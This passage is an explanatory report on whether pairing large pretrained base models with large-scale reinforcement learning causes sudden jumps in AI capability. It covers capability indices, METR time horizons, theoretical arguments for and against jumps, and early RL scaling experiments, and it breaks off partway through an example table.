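# Do Large Base Models Combined with Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning Produce Sudden Jumps in AI Capability?

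## The question and how AI progress is measured

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). These models learn from text and can then write prose, computer code and instructions for other software. Companies build them in two broad steps. The first, pretraining, teaches the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset. The second, post-training, covers all later training. Since 2024, a growing part of post-training has been reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely.

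A company generally gets a better model by spending more on either pretraining or RL. It is less clear what happens when it does both at once, at the largest scale it can afford. Capability might keep rising at the usual rate, or it might rise faster from then on. It might also jump once, so that a single release can do what forecasters expected only the following year, and then return to the usual rate.

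### From base model to flagship

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a study of three openly available models with 8 billion parameters each, lists about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Apertus 8B and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. These are small models, and companies seldom publish the figures for their flagship models.

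Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned a great deal but only continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce four more exam questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good worked examples, and then moves on to RL.

During RL, a model might be given a programming problem with a unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code does its job. The model writes, say, sixteen solutions, a computer runs the test on all of them, and five pass. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those five more likely and the steps in the other eleven less likely, then moves on to the next problem. A reward that comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer, is called a verifiable reward. Where such checks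 exist, RL is easy to run at scale because nobody has to read the solutions. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, names programming and mathematics as the natural targets for this reason.

Use of the method grew quickly in 2024 with reasoning models, which companies train with RL to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Other things changed in the same few months. Along with the heavier use of RL, Epoch AI lists the reasoning text itself and the extra computation that models began to use while answering. So a rise in scores after 2024 isn't necessarily due to RL, even if RL is the obvious explanation.

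Pretraining and RL draw on the same budget of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs. How best to split it is an open research question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for very small models, the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) treats pretraining, imitation and RL as one pipeline, in which pretraining takes the largest share and the best share for RL rises and later falls as the total budget grows. Neither result comes from a company's flagship model, and flagship models are far larger than 680 million parameters.

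Companies scaled pretraining and RL largely one at a time, first with bigger pretraining runs and then with much more RL on base models of a familiar size. The historical trend mostly reflects that sequence. If the two gains simply add up, the trend is a fair guide to what comes next. But RL starts from whatever the base model can already do, and a better base model might gain more from each unit of RL. In that case the gains would multiply, and the first model to have both at full scale could land well above the historical trend. Some people expected this to happen in 2025, and ryan_greenblatt (2025) compared that expectation with the year's progress to date in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The question became pressing when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In response, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether the model was a temporary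 boost or the start of a faster trend.

### Steady progress, level jumps and slope changes

A temporary boost and a faster trend look the same on the day a model is released. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and gives each one the same test. The first five models, released from month 0 to month 12, score 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108. The sixth comes out in month 15.

| Month | Steady progress | Level jump | Slope change |
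|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 15 | 110 | 116 | 116 |
| 18 | 112 | 118 | 124 |
| 21 | 114 | 120 | 132 |
| 24 | 116 | 122 | 140 |

A score of 110 in month 15 would continue the steady progress of 2 points a quarter. A score of 116 may be a level jump, a one-time gain above the previous trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. Or it may be the first sign of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself, here from 2 points a quarter to 8. The month 15 score is the same in both cases, so it can't show which has happened, but by month 24 the two would be 18 points apart.

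A little algebra shows why. Let G be the gap between the new score and the place where the old line pointed, J the size of any level jump, b the old rate, b′ the new rate, and t the time since the rate changed. Then

G = J + (b′ − b) × t

From the sixth release, we learn only that G is 6 points. The equation holds if J is 6 and the rate stays the same, or if J is 0 and the rate rises to 8 points a quarter from the fifth release on. It also holds for a mixture, such as a jump of 4 points and a new rate of 4 points a quarter, which would put the next model at 120. We need the seventh model's score to distinguish between these possibilities, and testing the sixth model more carefully can't replace it.

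The seventh model helps distinguish a jump in level from a change in slope if the test is precise enough. A score of 118 would fit a jump in level, and 124 would fit a change in slope. But if each score has an error of three or four points either way, a score of 121 would not settle the question, and a mixture of the two would remain possible. It is also possible that the sixth model's true score was 110 and that it scored higher by chance.

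With real data, analysts don't have to choose a pattern in advance. One of the curves Epoch AI fitted to past scores is a pair of independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. This fit can include both a jump in level and a change in slope, and it estimates the size of each from a series of releases.

### What counts as a discontinuity

A reader who doesn't know the test can't tell whether 6 points is a large jump, so it is clearer to convert the jump into time by dividing its size, J, by the earlier rate of progress, b. At 2 points a quarter, 6 extra points equal nine months of progress. Steady improvement would have reached 116 in month 24, but the model that scored 116 came out in month 15. A discontinuity is a level jump that is large when measured in months or years of progress at the earlier rate.

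There is no official threshold for a "large" jump. When releases come every three months, a two-month lead over the trend line is unremarkable, while a two-year lead would be very hard to dismiss. Most of the interesting cases fall in between, and they are harder to judge because the size of the lead depends on two choices the forecaster has to make.

One is the choice of trend. Suppose the invented company had released four earlier models, scoring 96, 97, 98 and 99, so that progress was slower before month 0 than after it. A forecaster who fits a straight line to all nine releases before the surprise gets a rate of 1.5 points a quarter and an expected score of about 108.6 for month 15. The same model is then 7.4 points above the trend, which is nearly fifteen months of progress at that rate, instead of the nine months calculated from the five recent releases. There is a good case for using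 only the recent releases, because they describe the rate at the time, but five points are not many to fit a line to.

The other choice is the metric. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" requires an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. He argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A higher score may well indicate a better model without showing how much better it is.

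Measuring progress in months solves only part of this problem. Months are equal in size, but to say that a model is nine months early, someone has to extend the old trend to scores that no earlier model reached, and the shape of that extension depends on the axis. Suppose the longest task a model can handle doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, and the next model manages 32 hours. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes the same space, the old trend extends to 16 hours, so the model is one doubling, or six months, ahead. On an ordinary axis, a straight line through the last two points extends to 12 hours. The model is 20 hours above that line, which rises 4 hours every six months, so it is thirty months ahead. The logarithmic axis is the sensible one here because the earlier points lie on a straight line only there, but the choice is rarely this clear with real data.

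### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and no single benchmark measures long-run progress well. Epoch AI explains that a bad model and a much worse one both score 0%, while a good model and a far better one both score near 100%. A benchmark can only separate models that score between these extremes, and models now move through that range quickly.

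The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many such short rulers into a long one. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them through a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1:

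expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes on either side of that point, so the same gain in capability can look like a jump on one benchmark and steady progress on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Further up the curve, scores rise more slowly even on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% there, and another 10 points of ECI would add only three or four percentage points.

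Models scored on more than one benchmark make it possible to place all the benchmarks on a single scale. In an invented example where every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A middling model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which the formula converts to a capability 20 points above the old model's. The middling model scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above the middling model's capability. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 40 points above the old model even though the two share no benchmark. The actual fit does this for all models and benchmarks at once and gives an uncertainty range for each result. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are informative.

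The formula doesn't fix where the scale begins or how big a point is. Epoch AI sets both arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This is the interval scale that Lewis says nobody has, though the *FAQ* claims it only in theory. The ECI has the advantage that its calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if scores rise in a straight line over the years, or bend, the method didn't create that pattern.

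The index's main weakness is that it reduces a model's capabilities to a single number, a simplification that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced it. The single number works better than one might expect, and the exceptions make sense. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the one with images. So if a company concentrates its RL on programming, the index can understate its model's gains in programming or overstate its gains elsewhere, depending on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues also think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them yet. This makes frontier models harder to measure, since the hardest benchmarks should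 be the most informative about them.

Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

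The human times come first. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no reliable time exists, it falls back on an estimate. The suite that METR (2026) documents has about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt simply passes or fails. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time t, the curve can be written as

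chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h and β are numbers that the fit finds for each model. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1. The model should then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With the same h and a β of 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the model reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes. Two models can share a time horizon and differ greatly in how far anyone would trust them with short jobs.

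The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, not people who already know the code. These horizons are also for software work. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

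METR's mathematics is nearly the same as the ECI's, but the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes a human. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A model that crossed this range could make a modest gain in ability and show more than three doublings on METR's chart, which would be a huge discontinuity at any plausible earlier rate of progress.

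There are too few tasks to measure the top of the range reliably. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks.

The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon fairly well from its capability score, and Epoch AI estimated when the ECI launched that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. This agreement is better evidence about the overall trend than about any one model. METR's error bars for a single horizon have typically spanned a factor of two either way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human times in several ways and found that the rate of progress changed by less than 10% in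 every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Some of this error affects all models alike, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them. METR thinks the remaining error is still large enough that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

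## Theoretical reasons to expect a jump, and reasons to expect none

No theory yet predicts a flagship model's abilities from how it was trained, but there are several partial arguments. Four of them suggest that a large base model and large-scale RL could together produce a level jump, though there are good replies to all four. A fifth, based on how little compute companies first used for RL, predicts a period of faster progress that eventually ends.

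### RL needs some successes to start from

The best-known argument for a jump concerns exploration, the model's search for attempts that earn a reward:

1. RL makes rewarded attempts more likely, so a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.
2. A better base model succeeds at least occasionally on more tasks, before any RL.
3. So a better base model lets RL teach tasks that were previously out of reach. If many tasks come within reach at once, capability jumps.

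Common RL methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem and shift the model towards those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from them, because none is above average and its parameters don't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, describes a run where the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model never managed the task.

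Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task and each succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@64, is

1 − (1 − p)^64

If p is 0.00001, the chance of at least one success is about 0.06%, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing from those attempts. If p is 0.01, the model still fails 99 times in 100, but the chance of at least one success is about 47%, so RL has a success to reinforce about half the time. Each success then raises p, which makes the next one more likely.

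More RL can make up for a worse base model. With 64,000 attempts instead of 64, the model with p at 0.00001 also has a 47% chance of at least one success. This chance depends roughly on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, which is the clearest reason to think that gains from pretraining and RL might multiply.

RL can also fail to teach sound reasoning to a weak base model that does earn rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has to pick the right operation at each step of a problem. If the model starts out picking correctly often enough, RL keeps strengthening the correct choice. If it doesn't, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer can earn as much reward as sound reasoning, and RL strengthens the faulty kind. Two base models that start just above and just below this threshold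 therefore end up far apart in how well they reason.

Something like this happens in practice. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models made no meaningful progress on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL brought substantial gains once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast in multiplication. A model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps of training, while a newer model with 4 billion learned to multiply five-digit and six-digit numbers.

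But the threshold isn't at a fixed model size. DeepSeek used RL to get a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of that model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, lists three other models of that size that reached between 37% and 56% through RL from a base model, two of them from a base that specialised in mathematics. Evidently the base model's size matters, but so does what it has learned, which a company can improve without a giant pretraining run.

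### Ways around the exploration threshold

Companies can show a model good solutions before RL, so it doesn't have to find its first success by luck. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter model that only imitated the larger R1's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL scored 47.0%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written by Josh You in May 2025, gives two more examples. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra both imitated other models' reasoning before a short RL stage, which used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining for Phi-4-reasoning and less than 1% for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Beren, a blogger who works on post-training, thinks the main bottlenecks in RL are good training tasks and enough example reasoning to get the model past the initial barrier, and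 that compute and model size matter less.

Huang and colleagues explain why imitation helps so much. RL with a single reward at the end doesn't show directly which of many steps mattered, and in their simplified model the learning signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the problem. Imitation corrects every step separately, and they prove that it can teach a model to solve problems well beyond the length at which RL stalls.

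Easier problems can help too. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a small model that never solved a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each. Four RL methods failed to teach it, including three designed for sparse rewards. The same base model learned to solve the puzzle with ordinary RL when the training data also included puzzles with five branches of five nodes each. Adding puzzles with only two branches didn't work, because the model learned to check two branches and give up.

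These methods weaken the argument for a jump, but less at the frontier than elsewhere. A 32-billion-parameter model can learn by copying R1, but the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy, so it must learn from human examples or its own rare successes. DeepSeek similarly says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Many thresholds can make a smooth average

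Even if every task has a sharp threshold, whether capability as a whole jumps depends on how tightly the thresholds cluster. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each new base model multiplies the success rate on every task by ten. If the thresholds are evenly spread, so that each tenfold gain brings ten more tasks within reach of RL, the score rises by 10 points per model. But if 60 of the tasks have nearly the same threshold, the score will rise by 60 points with a single model.

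There is good evidence for both patterns. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 tries. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The puzzles all needed much the same trick, so their thresholds were close together.

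Huang and colleagues trained models on multiplication problems of several lengths and varied the gaps between those lengths. When the gaps were small, models began to improve at each length shortly after the one below it. When the gaps were large, as with 4, 10 and 18 digits, progress on the next length stalled for a long time, and models never began to improve at the longest. Their theory explains progress through closely spaced difficulty levels as a relay, in which a model halfway to mastering one level already has some success at the next, so there is always some success to reinforce.

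A company that trains on a broad mix of tasks is closer to the smooth case, at least if it has chosen the mix sensibly. But Huang and colleagues varied only the length of problems, and real tasks differ in other ways. Many valuable tasks might depend on one missing skill, such as noticing one's own mistakes, in which case their thresholds would cluster. A sudden climb during training may not appear as a jump between releases, because customers see only the finished model. Researchers separately dispute whether apparent jumps of this kind come from how they score the tasks.

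### Small errors compound over long tasks

If a long task succeeds only when every step succeeds, a small gain in reliability per step becomes a large gain over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes them 61% of the time. So a modest improvement to the base model and another from RL might together produce a model that can finish work the old one usually failed to complete.

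Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the length of task H that a model completes with probability s, when it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to 50% gives the last column of this table.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
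| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The exploration threshold matters more on long tasks because errors compound. A base model that gets each step right 89% of the time completes 100 steps about once in 100,000 attempts, while one that is right 95.5% of the time does so about once in 100, which are the two success rates from the earlier example. A difference of six or seven percentage points per step might look unremarkable on a benchmark of short questions, but it could determine whether RL has any successes to reinforce.

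On its own, though, compounding doesn't produce a jump. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, whether the rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. If companies halve it at a steady pace, task length doubles at a steady pace, which is a straight line on the logarithmic axis METR uses for the time horizon. Sinha and colleagues make this point about METR's trend, noting that improvements in per-step accuracy can keep getting smaller while task length grows exponentially. The time horizon would jump only if the error rate itself fell suddenly.

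Combining a better base model with more RL need not produce a jump either. Suppose each halves the remaining error rate. Together they cut it to a quarter, and the model can complete tasks four times as long. On a logarithmic axis, this is two doublings, one from each. The combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains on that axis only if the two also helped each other in some other way, for example through exploration.

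The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best openly available model in the test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy fell partly because models became more likely to make mistakes once they had already made some.

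Reasoning models didn't have that weakness. In a version of the test that packed all the steps into one turn, DeepSeek-V3 answering directly couldn't complete even four steps, while R1, which DeepSeek built from it, completed more than 100. This is much better evidence for a jump than the formula. RL had given the model a new way of working, writing out its reasoning before answering, and the improvement was far larger than a slightly lower error rate would produce. But a company can introduce written-out reasoning only once, so another jump of this size would need another such change, perhaps a much better ability to recover from mistakes over days of work.

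### Some methods pay off more at larger scale

A training method may improve large models a lot while barely helping small ones. If a company first uses such a method on a full-size model, or first builds a model large enough for the method to start working, capabilities may jump.

The best evidence comes from pretraining. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that an LSTM needed 6 times as much compute to match a transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training compute, 28 times as much at 10¹⁷, and 91 times as much at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

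It is less certain whether RL behaves the same way. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, thinks this is rather likely, because RL can only improve a model that already succeeds sometimes, and performance under RL seems to level off much lower in small models. But Forethought calls the evidence suggestive and notes that nobody has measured the benefit of RL across scales as cleanly as MIT FutureTech did for pretraining.

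A benefit that grows with compute doesn't have to arrive suddenly. The increase from 6 to 28 to 91 is large but gradual, and a company that steadily expanded its training runs would gain the benefit over time. MIT FutureTech uses scale dependence to explain a smooth trend. The apparently steady flow of new ideas was mostly a few old ideas becoming more useful each year as training runs grew. A jump would require either a method with a sharp threshold or an unusually large increase in a company's compute.

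Companies also test methods on small models before they spend heavily on them. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, whose sample includes the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, reports that most of the compute goes to something other than the final run, so companies have plenty available for such tests. If a method's benefit grows with model size in these tests, the company can extrapolate to larger models and start using the method early.

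People disagree about how well this works. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at scale. A commenter on the article replies that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale. Both can be right, because researchers can discover a method in a small model even if it helps large models far more. But a method that fails completely below a certain size will look like a bad idea until someone tries it on a large model. And even if a company's own tests predicted a jump, it would still surprise everyone who hadn't seen the results.

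### Model sizes come in tiers

Companies usually sell models in a few sizes, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Larger models are generally more capable but cost more to train and run, so a company adds a new top size only when it has enough hardware and its customers can afford the model. The new model is several times larger than the company's previous largest, and it also has the usual improvements in training.

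A new tier could produce the level jump shown in the earlier table of invented scores. There, the sixth model gains 6 extra points from its size, and the seventh, which is no larger, gains only the usual 2.

A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applied this to Anthropic. The commenter guessed that Sonnet has 400 billion parameters, Opus 2 trillion and Mythos 10 trillion, each five times larger than the last, and argued that a company that adds a tier late sees a one-time gain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, was not surprised that Mythos was above Anthropic's trend, since it benefited from both time and size. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, similarly suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain a single strong result on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. The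 company might be unable to sustain such increases.

This is the simplest argument for a jump, and it doesn't depend on any special interaction between pretraining and RL. But earlier generations of models also grew in steps, so the trend already includes some new tiers, and only an unusually large or late step should stand out. A company can also release a model between two tiers, and rivals' models fill many of the gaps across the industry. A tier jump should therefore be easier to see in one company's models than in the whole industry's.

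Beren instead suspects that Mythos's larger base model brought broad but modest gains, at the high cost usual in pretraining, and that its huge improvement in cyberattacks came from RL on that specific skill. He calls this speculation without inside information. Comparing gains across areas would help test it, because a larger model should improve nearly all of them, while new RL tasks should help most in the areas they cover.

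### Many improvements, one trend

Another, more general reason to expect steady progress is that each new model combines many improvements, such as better chips, cleaner data, new training tasks and repaired bugs. If there are many of these, and they are mostly independent and similar in size, those that help more than expected roughly offset those that help less. Suppose progress of 2 points a quarter comes from 100 small improvements, each worth 0.02 points on average, give or take 0.02. The total then varies by only about 0.2 points from quarter to quarter. If the same progress comes from four larger improvements, each worth 0.5 points on average, give or take 0.5, the total varies by about 1 point.

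Ryan Greenblatt applies this reasoning to RL in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Some people had told him that companies had so far used only poor training tasks, and that capability would leap once they got good ones. He replies that better tasks probably drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes them. He adds that the trend continues only because companies keep finding improvements that feel enormous to the people working on them.

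He gives a similar answer to the idea that companies are making errors in their largest training runs and will leap ahead once they fix them. Even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be only about half a year of progress. Errors probably couldn't set a company back much more than that, because it could train at a quarter of the scale until it had fixed them.

Greenblatt doesn't rule out jumps. He counts perhaps two massive breaks in the trend over about 20 years: the arrival of deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining. That is roughly one a decade, though he also finds one every 7 years or one every 20 plausible. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably sped up progress somewhat in 2025 but didn't cause a break of that size.

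The argument that many small improvements average out to smooth progress is weaker than it looks, because it assumes the improvements are independent. A new generation of chips lets a company train a larger base model and do more RL on it in the same year, so two of the largest improvements may arrive together. Averaging over a hundred small changes doesn't smooth progress much if two big ones have the same cause.

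### RL compute had a lot of catching up to do

The remaining argument is that companies could scale up RL very quickly, because it is useful and they spent very little on it at first. Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale?*, puts the total training cost of the first reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise concludes that the large gains of OpenAI's o1, which popularised the approach, didn't come from a large increase in training compute.

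In a May 2025 article for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of the largest training runs before long, perhaps within a year. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly counting only RL, and announced this four months after o1's release. The total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so RL compute could grow only that fast once it caught up.

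How long RL compute takes to catch up with total training compute depends on the starting gap. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the total grows about fourfold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. A hundredfold gap would close in about 10 months and a thousandfold gap in about 15. Josh You didn't know the gap for OpenAI's models. The best public comparison was DeepSeek-R1, whose RL stage used an estimated 20% as much compute as its base model's pretraining, but that pretraining run was far smaller than the largest ones.

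Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, which is roughly the pattern in the scaling curves OpenAI has published. Three tenfold increases a year then add three times that number. Once RL has caught up, fourfold growth a year is only 0.6 of a tenfold increase, so the yearly gain from RL falls by four fifths. The result is a temporary slope change, in which progress speeds up for a year or two and then slows, while the models stay above the old trend. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end could mistake this for a level jump, but the gain arrives over many releases.

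The first half of this has happened. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models. RL's share of compute has also risen, though the public evidence is patchy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) reported that spending on RL was still generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later described companies as intent on scaling RL, and reported that OpenAI had used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone.

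According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. Digital Applied, an agency with a commercial interest in the subject, concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the frontier labs. One coding model isn't enough evidence for that, because RL compute passes pretraining compute sooner when the base model is small. RL's share of training compute at the leading companies has probably risen a great deal since 2024, but these sources don't show whether it has reached half.

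The slowdown is harder to find. Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (November 2026) that AI was improving at research faster than he had realised, and he attributed part of the recent speed-up to RL. That doesn't refute the catch-up argument, since RL may not have caught up everywhere, or another source of progress may have taken over as it did. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, in which case each unit of compute now produces more progress. The catch-up argument is compatible with this too, because progress could stay fast after the growth in compute slowed if better data and methods were behind most of the gains. But the simplest version of the argument, in which progress slows within a year or so, has not fit the evidence well.

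### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments could be true at once, and a single high score would be consistent with most of them, but their other predictions differ.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Exploration threshold | The same RL gives a better base model larger gains, above all on tasks the weaker one never solved in many attempts |
| Evenly spread difficulty | Single tasks go abruptly from failure to success, while the average over many tasks rises smoothly |
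| Imitation as a substitute | A weaker base model catches up after it studies good examples, with little extra RL |
| Compounding errors | Long tasks improve much more than short ones, and the time horizon jumps only if errors per step fall suddenly |
| Scale-dependent methods | The benefit of a method grows with model size, and a jump follows only a sharp threshold or a leap in compute |
| Model-size tiers | The jump comes with a larger and more expensive model, helps in most areas, and gives way to the old rate |
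| Many separate improvements | Most releases land close to the trend, with a massive break perhaps once a decade |
| RL catching up | Progress speeds up over many releases and slows when RL can grow only as fast as total compute |

Outsiders can check the predictions about tiers and catch-up against the release dates, prices and scores of the next few models. The exploration threshold is harder to test this way because a new flagship usually has a new base model, new training tasks and more RL at once. To test it, someone has to give several base models the same RL training and compare the gains.

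## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

Few researchers can afford to run the same RL on many base models. Taking one base model and steadily adding RL compute is cheaper, and it still shows whether scores rise smoothly or jump as compute grows, and whether researchers could have predicted the increase.

### One base model and a growing amount of RL

A team from Meta and several universities ran the first large study of this kind. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for an hour. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held back 1,000. After every 100 training steps the model attempted each of those 1,000 problems 16 times, and its average pass rate gave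 one point on a curve. The points lay close to an S-shape:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent, and R(C) is the model's pass rate at that compute. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

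Take a model that starts at 20% (R0 = 0.2) and has a ceiling of 80% (A = 0.8), with B = 1.

| RL compute | Pass rate |
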